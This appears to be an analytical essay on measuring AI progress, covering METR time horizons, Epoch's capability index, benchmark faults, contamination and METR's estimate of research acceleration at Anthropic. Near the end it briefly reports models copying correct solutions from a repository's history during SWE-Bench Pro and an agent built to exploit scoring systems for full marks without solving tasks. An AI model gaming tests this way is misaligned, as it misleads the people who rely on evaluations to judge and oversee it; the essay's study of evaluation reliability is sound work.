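Some evidence supports this second pattern. In its September report, OpenAI described agents as handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that researchers were also assigning longer-running tasks. By October, according to Infobae, each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent effort per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Much of that must be work nobody would have given an agent in the spring. Better models probably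 explain most of the rise in success rates, though the published figures do not show how much.

OpenAI sorts tasks by length, so a shift towards longer tasks cannot by itself change the rate for two-to-four-hour tasks, although a shift from writing code to monitoring training runs still can. OpenAI could account for this by publishing rates for each type of work at each length and averaging them with the same weights every month. Even then, researchers might delegate the easiest tasks within each type.

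A cleaner approach is to keep the task the same and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast.

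People's choices about what to delegate can't affect the pilot's speed-up estimate. But the pilot has only one task, so it can't show how much the speed-up varies between tasks. Adding participants would make the estimate for this script more precise, but it wouldn't make it a better guide to other research.

### How far the charts are from the workplace

Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* argues that company data prove the famous charts badly misleading. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. He finds that the time horizons predicted from models' ECI scores are 41 times as long as his figure for Google and 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI.

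There is certainly a gap, since OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on the more easily verified tasks in METR's original suite. But the factor of 33 has several causes, and not all of them are failures of the benchmark.

One is extrapolation. A 33-fold gap over 16 minutes implies a horizon of almost nine hours, but the longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which makes the gap 15-fold. Naam may well be right that people should not convert ECI scores into hours, but METR's measurements do not depend on that conversion.

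Part of the gap may also come from whose time is measured. METR times newcomers, and on its own code base they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect researchers who know their code, a task that takes them 16 minutes could take a newcomer between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. The top of that range would close the 15-fold gap. Naam acknowledges the issue and allows for a factor of ten, which is too small to explain his 33-fold gap but would explain most of the 15-fold one.

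The choice of an 80% success rate matters too. The rough fit to OpenAI's October figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of 16 or 17 minutes, which is close to Naam's figure. At the 50% level, the gap to METR's estimate for Mythos is only about sevenfold. High success rates are hard to reach in any workplace where some requests are impossible. If a tenth of the tasks cannot be done, an agent must pass 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Given the slope of OpenAI's data, this makes its 80% horizon almost three times shorter, so Naam's adjustment is necessary and its size is important.

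Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. The same rough fit is consistent with this: between March and October, its 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16 or 17, while its 50% horizon becomes 2.6 times longer. But the 80% result is sensitive to small changes in the data. If the March success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 11% instead of 13%, the March horizon would have been 22 minutes, and the fit would show a decline by October. Naam had figures for shorter tasks and more months, so his trend is better supported than this two-point comparison. It still covers only four months at one company, and the choice of delegated tasks kept changing during that time.

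Kinniment and colleagues found that METR's own results on its costlier tasks come closer to OpenAI's figures, which suggests that better tasks can narrow the gap. If benchmarks measured a skill unrelated to real work, there would be no reason for the two to converge as the tasks improved. The finding supports Naam's complaint about cheap, tidy tasks but undermines his broader claim that the charts are wrong. A 16-hour horizon on METR's suite is a poor estimate of how long anyone can leave an agent alone with a real project, but it is reasonable evidence that the agent is far more capable than one with a 16-minute horizon.

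### Whether benchmarks share one ability

New kinds of work would matter less if a single underlying ability governed performance on all of them. Testers could then measure it with whatever tasks were cheapest. Epoch AI looked for signs of this by comparing how different benchmarks rank the same models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put models in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. For pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, it was 0.79, and for pairs from different categories it was 0.68. (A later paragraph of Epoch's notes swaps those last two figures, but its conclusion fits this order.)

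A drop from 0.79 to 0.68 is surprisingly small, and Epoch cites the broad agreement as a reason for building a single index. But some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common, and with so few, two unrelated tests would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

Epoch also points out that benchmark scores can correlate because newer models, trained with more computing power, tend to be better at nearly everything. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated in a group of children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age. If two benchmarks each correlate at 0.85 with release date, they will correlate at about 0.72 with each other even if they are uncorrelated among models of the same age. That is almost exactly the median correlation Epoch found. The correlations are therefore good evidence that AI models have improved broadly, but much weaker evidence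 about which of this month's models is best at a particular job.

The order of the leading models does change with the subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee compared versions of the ECI for separate fields. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

Desai and colleagues reached a similar result for capability with different tests. Their 17 capability benchmarks came under four headings, including reasoning and knowledge. Benchmarks under different headings often agreed as well as benchmarks under the same one. Their models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so general differences in strength probably explain much of this, just as release dates do in Epoch's data. A company's separate "reasoning"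 and "knowledge" scores may still measure nearly the same thing.

The results were quite different for the other 39 benchmarks, which covered seven safety concepts. Benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often agreed only weakly. This does not make them bad tests, since two bias benchmarks may reasonably cover different groups or kinds of harm. But a good result on one is little reassurance about the others, so a second or third safety benchmark can add more information than another reasoning test.

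Benchmarks with the same design, such as the same way of scoring answers, also sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks of the same concept. A suite of multiple-choice questions from ten subjects may therefore be less varied than the number of subjects suggests. Desai and colleagues used only benchmarks that a computer could score and that needed a single reply from the model, which excluded the most different kinds of work. Epoch's staff tasks and METR's evaluation designs would meet neither condition.

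Even a perfect correlation between two benchmarks would not show how well models do on the second. Both would rank the models identically even if every model's success rate on the second were a tenth of its rate on the first. The AI judges of freelance work likewise put the models in the right order but gave them two to three times the scores they deserved. Tests of familiar work can often identify the stronger model, but finding out whether it is good enough for some other job requires testing it on that job.

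## Combined indices, where one new result can move every score

Benchmarks mostly agree on which models are stronger, and Epoch AI's ECI combines them into one measure of general capability. It estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the capability of every model together, because models take different tests and a plain average could rank a weak model first if it took only easy ones. So each model's ECI score depends on how the other models did, and it can change even when nobody has retested the model.

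### One scale for models and benchmarks

The equation behind the ECI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's steepness, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is the one METR uses in its success curves. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

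Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50% on it, one at 160 should score 73%, and one at 170 should score 88%. Going from 190 to 200 raises the expected score only from 98.2% to 99.3%, so this benchmark is little use for comparing models that strong.

The equation can link two benchmarks even if no model has taken both. Suppose every α is 0.1 and an old benchmark has a difficulty of 120. An old model scores 73% on it, which puts the model at 130. It scores 27% on a medium-difficulty benchmark, which puts that benchmark at 140. A new model scores 73% on the medium-difficulty benchmark and 27% on a hard one, which puts the new model at 150 and the hard benchmark at 160. The hard benchmark is therefore 40 points above the old one.

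Errors pass along the same chain. If the old model had scored 32% on the middling benchmark instead of 27%, that benchmark, the new model and the hard benchmark would all be 2.5 points lower on the index. In practice, neighbouring benchmarks usually share many models, so one odd result shifts the scores less.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Some scores came from Epoch's own runs, which use consistent test conditions, and others from outside sources, where the scaffold often differs between models. The fit minimised the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values of C, D and α. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted equation explained 81% of the variation on average, which is good for a method that reduces each model to one number.

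The scores show only relative positions. Adding 10 to every C and D leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Setting the scale therefore requires fixing two values, like the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer. In the paper, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

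### A new score without a new test

Suppose a model's only result is 50% on a benchmark with an estimated difficulty of 150. Its estimated capability must then also be 150. Two stronger models, with capabilities of 158 and 162 based on other tests, then take the benchmark. With a steepness of 0.1, they should score 69% and 77%, but they score 60% and 69%. Those scores fit a difficulty of 154. If the program raises the benchmark's difficulty to 154, the first model's estimated capability also rises to 154, because the 50% is still its only result. By the conversion from the ECI's launch, that 4-point increase corresponds to a time horizon 1.7 times as long.

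If a model has only one result, the extreme case, its estimated capability can always adjust to fit that result. The model therefore has no influence on the benchmark's estimated difficulty, and its score rises or falls with that difficulty. If the model had four results of equal weight, a 4-point change in one benchmark's difficulty would move its score by about 1 point. This is partly why Epoch AI requires at least four results before it gives a model a score.

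Even so, Epoch warns users that scores "may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed". The shift in the example is probably an improvement, because the later results gave a better estimate of how hard the test was.

A changed estimate for either of the two models that fix the scale can also change the scores of all the others. Suppose the program puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 2.0 in its own units and GPT-5 at 2.8. The gap of 0.8 units then represents 20 ECI points, so a model at 3.2 units gets 160 and a model at 1.2 units gets 110. If new results raise GPT-5 to 2.9 units and leave the other three estimates unchanged, GPT-5's published score stays at 150, but the same 20 points now cover 0.9 units. The strongest model's score therefore falls to 156.7 and the weakest model's rises to 112.2.

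New benchmarks also lead to revisions. The index used 41 benchmarks in June 2026, three more than the paper did. In early July, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch had added nine benchmarks to its wider database in June and then another 13. The first nine covered agentic work, cybersecurity, algorithm engineering, forecasting and research-level physics. Seven of the latest additions feed into the ECI. If those seven were not already among the 41, the number of benchmarks in the index grew by about a sixth in a few weeks.

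Such additions can favour one company's models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Epoch had found the same pattern in an earlier analysis and named it "Claudiness". Adding programming tests to the index should raise Claude models' scores relative to Gemini models' scores, and adding image tests should do the opposite.

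How questions are grouped into benchmarks also matters. The ECI uses each model's average score on a benchmark, not its results on individual questions. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore make its questions count about twice as much, even though no model had answered anything new.

A revision of a point or two can matter because the leading models' scores are close together. In Ho and colleagues' fit, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 on the paper's scale, and o3 and Grok 4 each had 2.51. The top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another. The best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, so less than five months of progress separated the first from the tenth. The paper's error bars show how far a single value can move before the total error of the fit rises by 5%. They help identify which estimates are less certain, but they are not 95% confidence intervals.

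Claims about how long a model led the index can depend on equally small gaps. Mantell and Stewart reported that GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year, far longer than any model since. Claude 3 Opus came out a year after GPT-4 and scored only 0.07 units higher in the 2025 fit, which is less than seven weeks of progress. A refit could erase that gap and lengthen GPT-4's time in the lead.

### Missing results and flattering ones

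Most models have never been tested on most benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had scores for about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a similar scale, largely from Epoch's data, to measure how fast the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen. That scale covers 782 models and 64 benchmarks, but fewer than 8% of the pairs have a score.

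Zhu's estimates were more precise for the strongest models than for the weakest. The median standard error was 0.084 for the most capable fifth of models and 0.187 for the least capable fifth. Zhu had expected the opposite because the strongest models saturate so many tests, but companies and leaderboards test the newest models on the most benchmarks, which more than made up for saturation. METR's time horizons, by contrast, have the widest intervals for the strongest models. When a combined index is used to measure trends, the least precise scores are those of the older models that set the starting pace. In Zhu's data, the typical standard error was twice as large for models from 2024 as for models from 2026.

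A model's published scores may also be its better ones. Suppose a company runs its model on eight benchmarks and publishes the best four. If the capability implied by each result varies by about 3 points around the true value, the published four will overstate the model's capability by about 2 points on average. When Epoch or someone else later adds results for the other four, the model's ECI score will fall.

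Selective reporting affects other models as well. If companies publish a result on some benchmark only when their model does unusually well, the benchmark looks easier than it is. When an independent tester runs another model on that benchmark and reports the result regardless of the outcome, that model gets too little credit for its score.

Epoch AI acknowledges that companies may report only their best results, and tries to limit the effect by running its own evaluations and using independent leaderboards that publish every outcome. This helps most for recent models. In Zhu's data, developers supplied 26% of all scores but 40% of those on the ten benchmarks that connect older models to newer ones. Many of those developer-supplied scores date from years when few others were testing, and nobody can now replace them all.

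Running every test independently would not stop companies from training their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If they do, the ECI understates the lead of closed models.

### Refitting everything or fixing the anchors

Epoch refits the whole index whenever new results come in, while Zhu's method keeps part of the scale fixed. It first estimates the difficulty and steepness of ten *anchor* benchmarks, then holds those values constant and places all the other benchmarks relative to them. To qualify as an anchor, a benchmark needed at least ten scores from before July 2024 and at least ten from after, and the later models' scores had to differ enough to separate strong models from weak ones.

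Fixed anchors prevent a new benchmark with few results from distorting the part of the scale that links old models to new ones. In the earlier example, if the benchmark had been an anchor, its difficulty could not have moved from 150 to 154, and the first model would have kept its score even if 150 was wrong. Epoch's two anchor models constrain the scale much less because they set only the zero point and the size of a unit, so the difficulty of every benchmark can still change.

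A flaw in a fixed anchor spreads to everything measured against it. Suppose a new model has a true capability of 160 and should score 73% on an anchor with a difficulty of 150. Some of the anchor's questions were in its training data, so it scores 88%, which places it at 170. It then scores 50% on a new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is estimated at 170 instead of 160. Any later model that scores 50% on the new benchmark is also placed at 170, even if its training data included none of the anchor's questions.

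Joint refitting does not solve this. If many new models do suspiciously well on an old benchmark, refitting may reduce the benchmark's estimated difficulty, which lowers the scores of the older models tested on it. Either way, the gap between the old models and the new ones is too wide. Joint refitting helps only if enough clean benchmarks also connect the two groups, because their results can then outweigh the contaminated ones.

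Zhu checked for contamination by looking for anchors on which newer models did better or worse than older models of the same overall capability. Six of the nine anchors that this method could test showed such differences. Contamination would explain them, though models from different years also differ in other ways.

Zhu then rebuilt the scale without those six. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. But the estimated price of AI at constant capability fell much more slowly. The table shows the annual fall between January 2025 and July 2026 under three ways of handling errors in the capability estimates.

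| Treatment of errors in capability | All ten anchors | Without the six suspect anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 59% | 32% |
| Shrink uncertain estimates towards the average | 53% | 30% |
| Draw repeatedly from each model's plausible range | 40% | 29% |

The average capability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations in both versions. The difference came from the relation between capability and price. When Zhu ignored errors in the estimates, dropping the six anchors halved the extra price associated with each standard deviation of capability. A price index depends on the distances between models, which can differ between two scales even when both put the models in nearly the same order.

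With repeated draws, the method Zhu had chosen in advance, the change between the two anchor sets was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The suspect list also came from Zhu's own tests, so the slower fall cannot confirm that the six anchors were contaminated. It does show that near-perfect agreement on rankings does not guarantee reliable estimates of the rate of progress.

Saturated anchors cause a different error. On a test like MMLU, faulty questions limit even a perfect model to about 93%. With a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, that score corresponds to a capability of 176, and further progress would not raise the estimate. Zhu excluded benchmarks that were already saturated, but an anchor can saturate later.

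Zhu's method is also sensitive to small differences near the ceiling because it fits the log-odds of each score. In log-odds, the step from 98% to 99% is more than 17 times as large as the step from 50% to 51%. Ho and colleagues fit the scores themselves, so the two steps count equally. Fitting the scores directly is safer on nearly saturated benchmarks, where one percentage point may reflect a few badly written questions.

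Joint refitting makes better use of the data for comparing this month's models. Frozen versions of the index would also help readers who follow a trend over several years, because they could then separate the effect of new models from the effect of a refit. Epoch publishes the code for the ECI, so outsiders can already test how much a given benchmark affects the scores.

### Telling an acceleration from noise

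People usually measure acceleration on the ECI by dividing the recent gain in points per year by the earlier gain. Stretching the whole scale multiplies both gains by the same factor, so this ratio doesn't depend on the choice of anchor models, but it does change when the distances between particular models change.

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly such a ratio could reveal that progress had sped up. They simulated benchmark results in which models suddenly began to improve twice as fast, while new benchmarks kept getting harder at a steady rate. They then fitted their index to the results and drew two connected lines through the best models' scores, using a program to find where the lines should meet. With moderate noise, the method detected the speed-up within two to three months.

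Noise affected detection time more than the size of the speed-up did. Detection took about four times as long when noise rose from half to four times the moderate level. More seriously, when the simulated world had no acceleration, the method still falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and 54% in the worst conditions.

With a false alarm rate of 38%, an alarm should multiply the odds of a real acceleration by only 2.6, even if the method never misses one. That would raise a 20% chance of an acceleration to about 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to prompt further investigation and combining it with other evidence.

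On the real data, the program found a break in April 2024. The best models gained 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 afterwards, or 1.95 times as much, just short of the twofold threshold for an alarm. Other evidence supports this speed-up. Kwa and colleagues had seen a similar change in time horizons. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared how well different curves predicted held-out data and found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of its four capability measures.

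The set of models in a data series can create or hide a trend. The first version of Zhu's paper reported that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 a year on a logarithmic scale, and the November 2026 version gives 0.51. The first version included August 2026, the only month for which Zhu took prices from live web pages instead of archived ones. Of the 295 listings in July, 286 disappeared in August, and 233 of August's 242 listings were new. Among the 203 models with a price in both months, the median price change was zero, so most of August's apparent price fall came from the change of source.

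### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

The choice of models became a public dispute in November 2026, after METR investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes the company's unreleased models. METR's main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express, is that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

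Earlier estimates were lower. According to the blogger thezvi, Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before, in the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5. The equivalent document for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said its figure was higher because it had added new unreleased models. All these figures fall within METR's interval, so the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 could be chance, or the newest models could be improving even faster.

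Anthropic finished training the three newest of these models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. They are at the end of the trend line, where each point has the most influence on the slope. The unreleased models' scores keep climbing after Claude Mythos Preview, which makes it hard to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with that model and otherwise kept its old pace. As thezvi concedes, someone who looked only at public models could argue this.

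A jump can still account for part of the measured speed-up. If models gain a steady 15 points a year, plus a one-off jump of 5 points midway through the year, a straight line fitted to that year's results would have a slope of 22.5 points a year, which looks like a 1.5-fold acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview and found that the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the new line started ten weeks later. These are rough fits to a few points on a published chart, but they suggest that progress sped up even if Mythos was also a one-off jump.

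Unreleased models could also make the line steeper, because a company's best internal model is usually ahead of its best public one and most of the unreleased models METR names are recent. The effect is probably small. dprkay notes that two of these models have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new pace of 29 points a year. If half of the past year's models were ahead by that much, the slope would rise by at most about 2.5 points a year. Removing that increase would lower the ratio from 1.9 to a little over 1.7.

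Including models from other labs makes a bigger difference, lowering METR's estimate to 1.4, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The same article reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The 1.4 does not contradict the 1.9, which is about Anthropic's own pace rather than that of a wider group of models.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers an explanation for the gap. On the ordinary ECI, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Suppose that two companies each gain 10 points a year, and that one doubles its pace in 2024 and the other at the end of 2025. A chart of the best model from either company would show one doubling, in 2024. A chart of only the second company's models would accurately show a doubling at the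 end of 2025, even though the industry's pace didn't double again then.

If that is right, the speed-up at Anthropic may be partly due to the late arrival of methods that had already sped up OpenAI. METR thinks that AI assistance now accounts for most of the acceleration, but that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. The index measures only how fast scores rise, so it cannot identify the cause. For that, METR relied on other evidence, such as interviews and internal data, most of which readers cannot check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

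Another worry is that Anthropic may tune its models to its internal benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises this as a reason the company's index might run ahead of Epoch's independent results. Such tuning could inflate AECI scores, but it is unlikely to explain the whole acceleration, since nostalgebraist sees Anthropic's change of pace in the ordinary ECI too.

METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 or 3. It cautions that AECI consists of tasks that are easy to verify, and that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The acceleration is a ratio with that earlier pace as its denominator, so an unusually slow period would inflate it. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20% faster than METR measured for those years, the acceleration is about 1.6 instead of 1.9.

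METR's estimate matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold that applies when AI plausibly makes capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the company's research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) The estimate of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, is compatible with that reading but does not establish it. METR also compares current progress with the overall rate before October 2025, rather than the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic sustained a faster rate for part of that period, the ratio relevant to the policy is lower.

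## Corrected tests and changed test conditions

A capability index inherits the faults of the benchmarks it combines, and many benchmarks are faulty. In October 2026, Elliot Stewart of Epoch AI announced that Epoch had started auditing AI benchmarks under the name Benchmark Reviews. Of the first 15, Epoch verified four, labelled nine flawed and left two undecided.

Epoch AI labels the benchmark SWE-bench Verified as flawed. Each of its 500 problems starts from a real bug report. The model gets the report and the code, and automatic tests check whether its fix works. Three developers checked every problem when the benchmark was made, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still puts the error rate at 5–10%.

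### What a few broken items do to a score

Suppose 5% of a test's items are impossible to pass, perhaps because the answer key is wrong. A model that solves a share s of the sound items scores 0.95 × s, so a perfect model scores 95%. This does little harm in the middle of the range, where models that solve 50% and 60% of the sound items score 47.5% and 57%.

Among the highest-scoring models, broken items cause most of the failures. If one model fails 2% of the sound items and another fails 1%, the better model makes half as many real mistakes. But with the broken items included, their scores are 93.1% and 94.1%, so the better model appears to fail only 14% less often.

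Broken items can even reverse the ranking of two models, because models sometimes pass them by luck or because they have seen the expected answer. A model that solves 97% of the sound items and passes half of the broken ones scores 94.7%. A model that solves 99% of the sound items and none of the broken ones scores lower.

SWE-bench Verified may have reached this point. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists top scores of 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2% on 1 September 2026. Epoch estimates that 5–10% of the problems are faulty. If those problems were all impossible, no model could score above 90–95%, so either the estimate is too high or models are passing some of the faulty problems. The top two models are only three problems apart out of 500, so the faulty ones could easily decide which comes first.

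The same thing is clearer on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of them are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined these, a researcher made the final decisions, and 200 were judged broken. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken.

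Yet the best score had climbed to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even if the top model passed all 482 tasks that the engineers had not flagged, it must also have passed at least 105 that they marked as broken.

Some of those passes were easy to get because they were on tasks whose tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. OpenAI calls these low-coverage tasks. But the engineers named low coverage as the most common problem in only about 69 tasks, so at least 36 of the 105 passes were on tasks with a different main fault. Other tasks had misleading instructions, or tests that required details the instructions left out. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the instructions specified one space and the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

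Faults therefore push scores in both directions. If the tests reject a share a of good solutions and accept a share b of bad ones, a model with a true success rate s scores

s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

When a and b are both 10%, a model with a true rate of 50% scores 50% because the faults cancel. A model with a true rate of 90% scores 82%, and one with a true rate of 20% scores 26%. Correcting the test would raise the strongest model's score, lower the weakest model's, and leave the middle one's unchanged.

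### Finding faults in the pattern of answers

Checking thousands of questions by hand is slow. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for suspicious questions using only the record of which models answered each question correctly.

They started from the usual practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that average captures everything the test reveals about a model's ability, the chance of a right answer must follow the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory:

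p = σ(θ − z)

Here θ is the model's ability, z is the question's difficulty, and σ is the same function as in METR's curve. Under this equation, a stronger model does better on every question. Results on any two questions should therefore be positively correlated, and a question that correlates poorly with the rest may be flawed.

If a four-option question has the wrong answer marked as correct, a weak model that guesses will pick that answer about a quarter of the time. A strong model that knows the right answer will hardly ever pick it. Success on the question therefore falls as ability rises, which should not happen on a sound question.

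For each of nine benchmarks, the researchers ranked the questions by their average correlation with the others and gave the 50 most suspicious to expert reviewers. The method did best on one benchmark, where 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws. Picking questions at random would find far fewer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, so a random 50 would contain four or five.

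The experts found three types of fault:

- Ambiguous questions. In a safety test written partly in slang, some models took "bird" literally instead of as a word for a woman, and wrote stories about birds. They got better marks than models that understood it.
- Wrong answers. In a Thai exam, software that read the questions from images seems to have turned a seven into a three, which removed the correct option.
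- Bad grading. One maths question asked for a total in dollars, and the scoring program accepted $7 but rejected $7.00.

Grading was the biggest problem on GSM8K as run by HELM, the leaderboard that supplied the results. About 30 of the first 100 questions were invalid, and about 28 of those had grading faults. The answer keys were mostly fine, so another tester could get quite different results on the same questions with a better scoring program.

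The method cannot detect faulty questions that every model fails, which are the ones that cap scores, because their results do not vary and so cannot correlate with results on other questions. It also relies on the assumption that one ability explains the results, so a sound question that needs an unusual skill can look faulty. Deleting every flagged question would make the test more internally consistent but narrower. The expert review is meant to prevent this.

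Truong and colleagues also recommend using results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations. Few new tests have been run on that many models, and the hardest ones would yield little information anyway because most models fail nearly every item on them.

### What repairs have done to scores

Most large repairs so far have raised scores. Terminal-Bench tests AI agents on tasks they carry out through a computer's command line. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that an audit found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and that scores across 19 agents rose by up to 12 points after the repairs. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1%, or about 11 tasks if the figure is in percentage points. Anyone who compared its new score with a rival's old one would have seen a large lead that came mostly from the repairs.

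The agents' ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the two versions of the test. This is somewhat reassuring for people who use the test to choose an agent, but not for people who want to know how much of this work agents can do.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's own set of very hard mathematics problems, needed even more correction. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the figure was 42% of the original 350 problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the corrections and rankings stayed broadly similar.

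A capable model can lose marks on such a test when a problem is worded incorrectly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one public sample problem had a wording mistake before an earlier correction, and several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written.

Rankings are less stable when the models' scores are close together. Truong and colleagues note that a correction that affected about 5% of the questions in GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-last to second place. Nearly all the models could do school maths, so a few bad questions were enough to reorder them. A much larger repair to Terminal-Bench left most of the agents in place, presumably because their scores were more spread out.

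Auditors do not always agree on how many of a test's answers are wrong. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert questions. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports FutureHouse's estimate that about 30% of the answers are likely wrong, and adds that Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, later found 18% in its own check. If a model cannot earn credit on those questions, a perfect model would score about 70% by FutureHouse's estimate and 82% by Scale AI's.

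The same article mentions a fault that developed after the release of OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Some of its tasks use live websites. When the sites changed, the scoring code stopped recognising correct results, and scores in the Chrome browser section came out 28% too low. A model retested a year later could therefore appear to have got worse.

Some scoring changes alter what is measured instead of correcting an error. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three software projects reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests and would have rejected many of the fixes. The automatic tests check whether the code works, while maintainers also care whether they want it in their project. The original score can therefore still be an accurate estimate of how often the code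 works, even if the score by the maintainers' standard is lower.

### Leaked answers and copied solutions

Even an error-free test can give inflated scores if models have seen the answers in training, which is known as *contamination*. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that the models tested could reproduce reference fixes or exact details of the problem statements. Models that had seen a problem were also more likely to pass it.

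Leaks and badly written tests make each other worse. When a test requires a detail that the instructions omit, only a model that has seen the original fix can pass without guessing. This is one way a model can score well on tasks that auditors call broken. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation after the audit in July.

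Models can also find answers during the test itself. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models had copied the correct solution from the project's stored history. After the firm replaced it with a different benchmark, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Copying probably explains only part of this change, since the new benchmark also contains different tasks. Still, the problem is widespread. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent built to exploit scoring systems that got full marks on several benchmarks without solving anything.

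Evaluators usually check for contamination by comparing results on public and private tasks. METR's version of this check cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, which at first looks like a sign of memorised answers.

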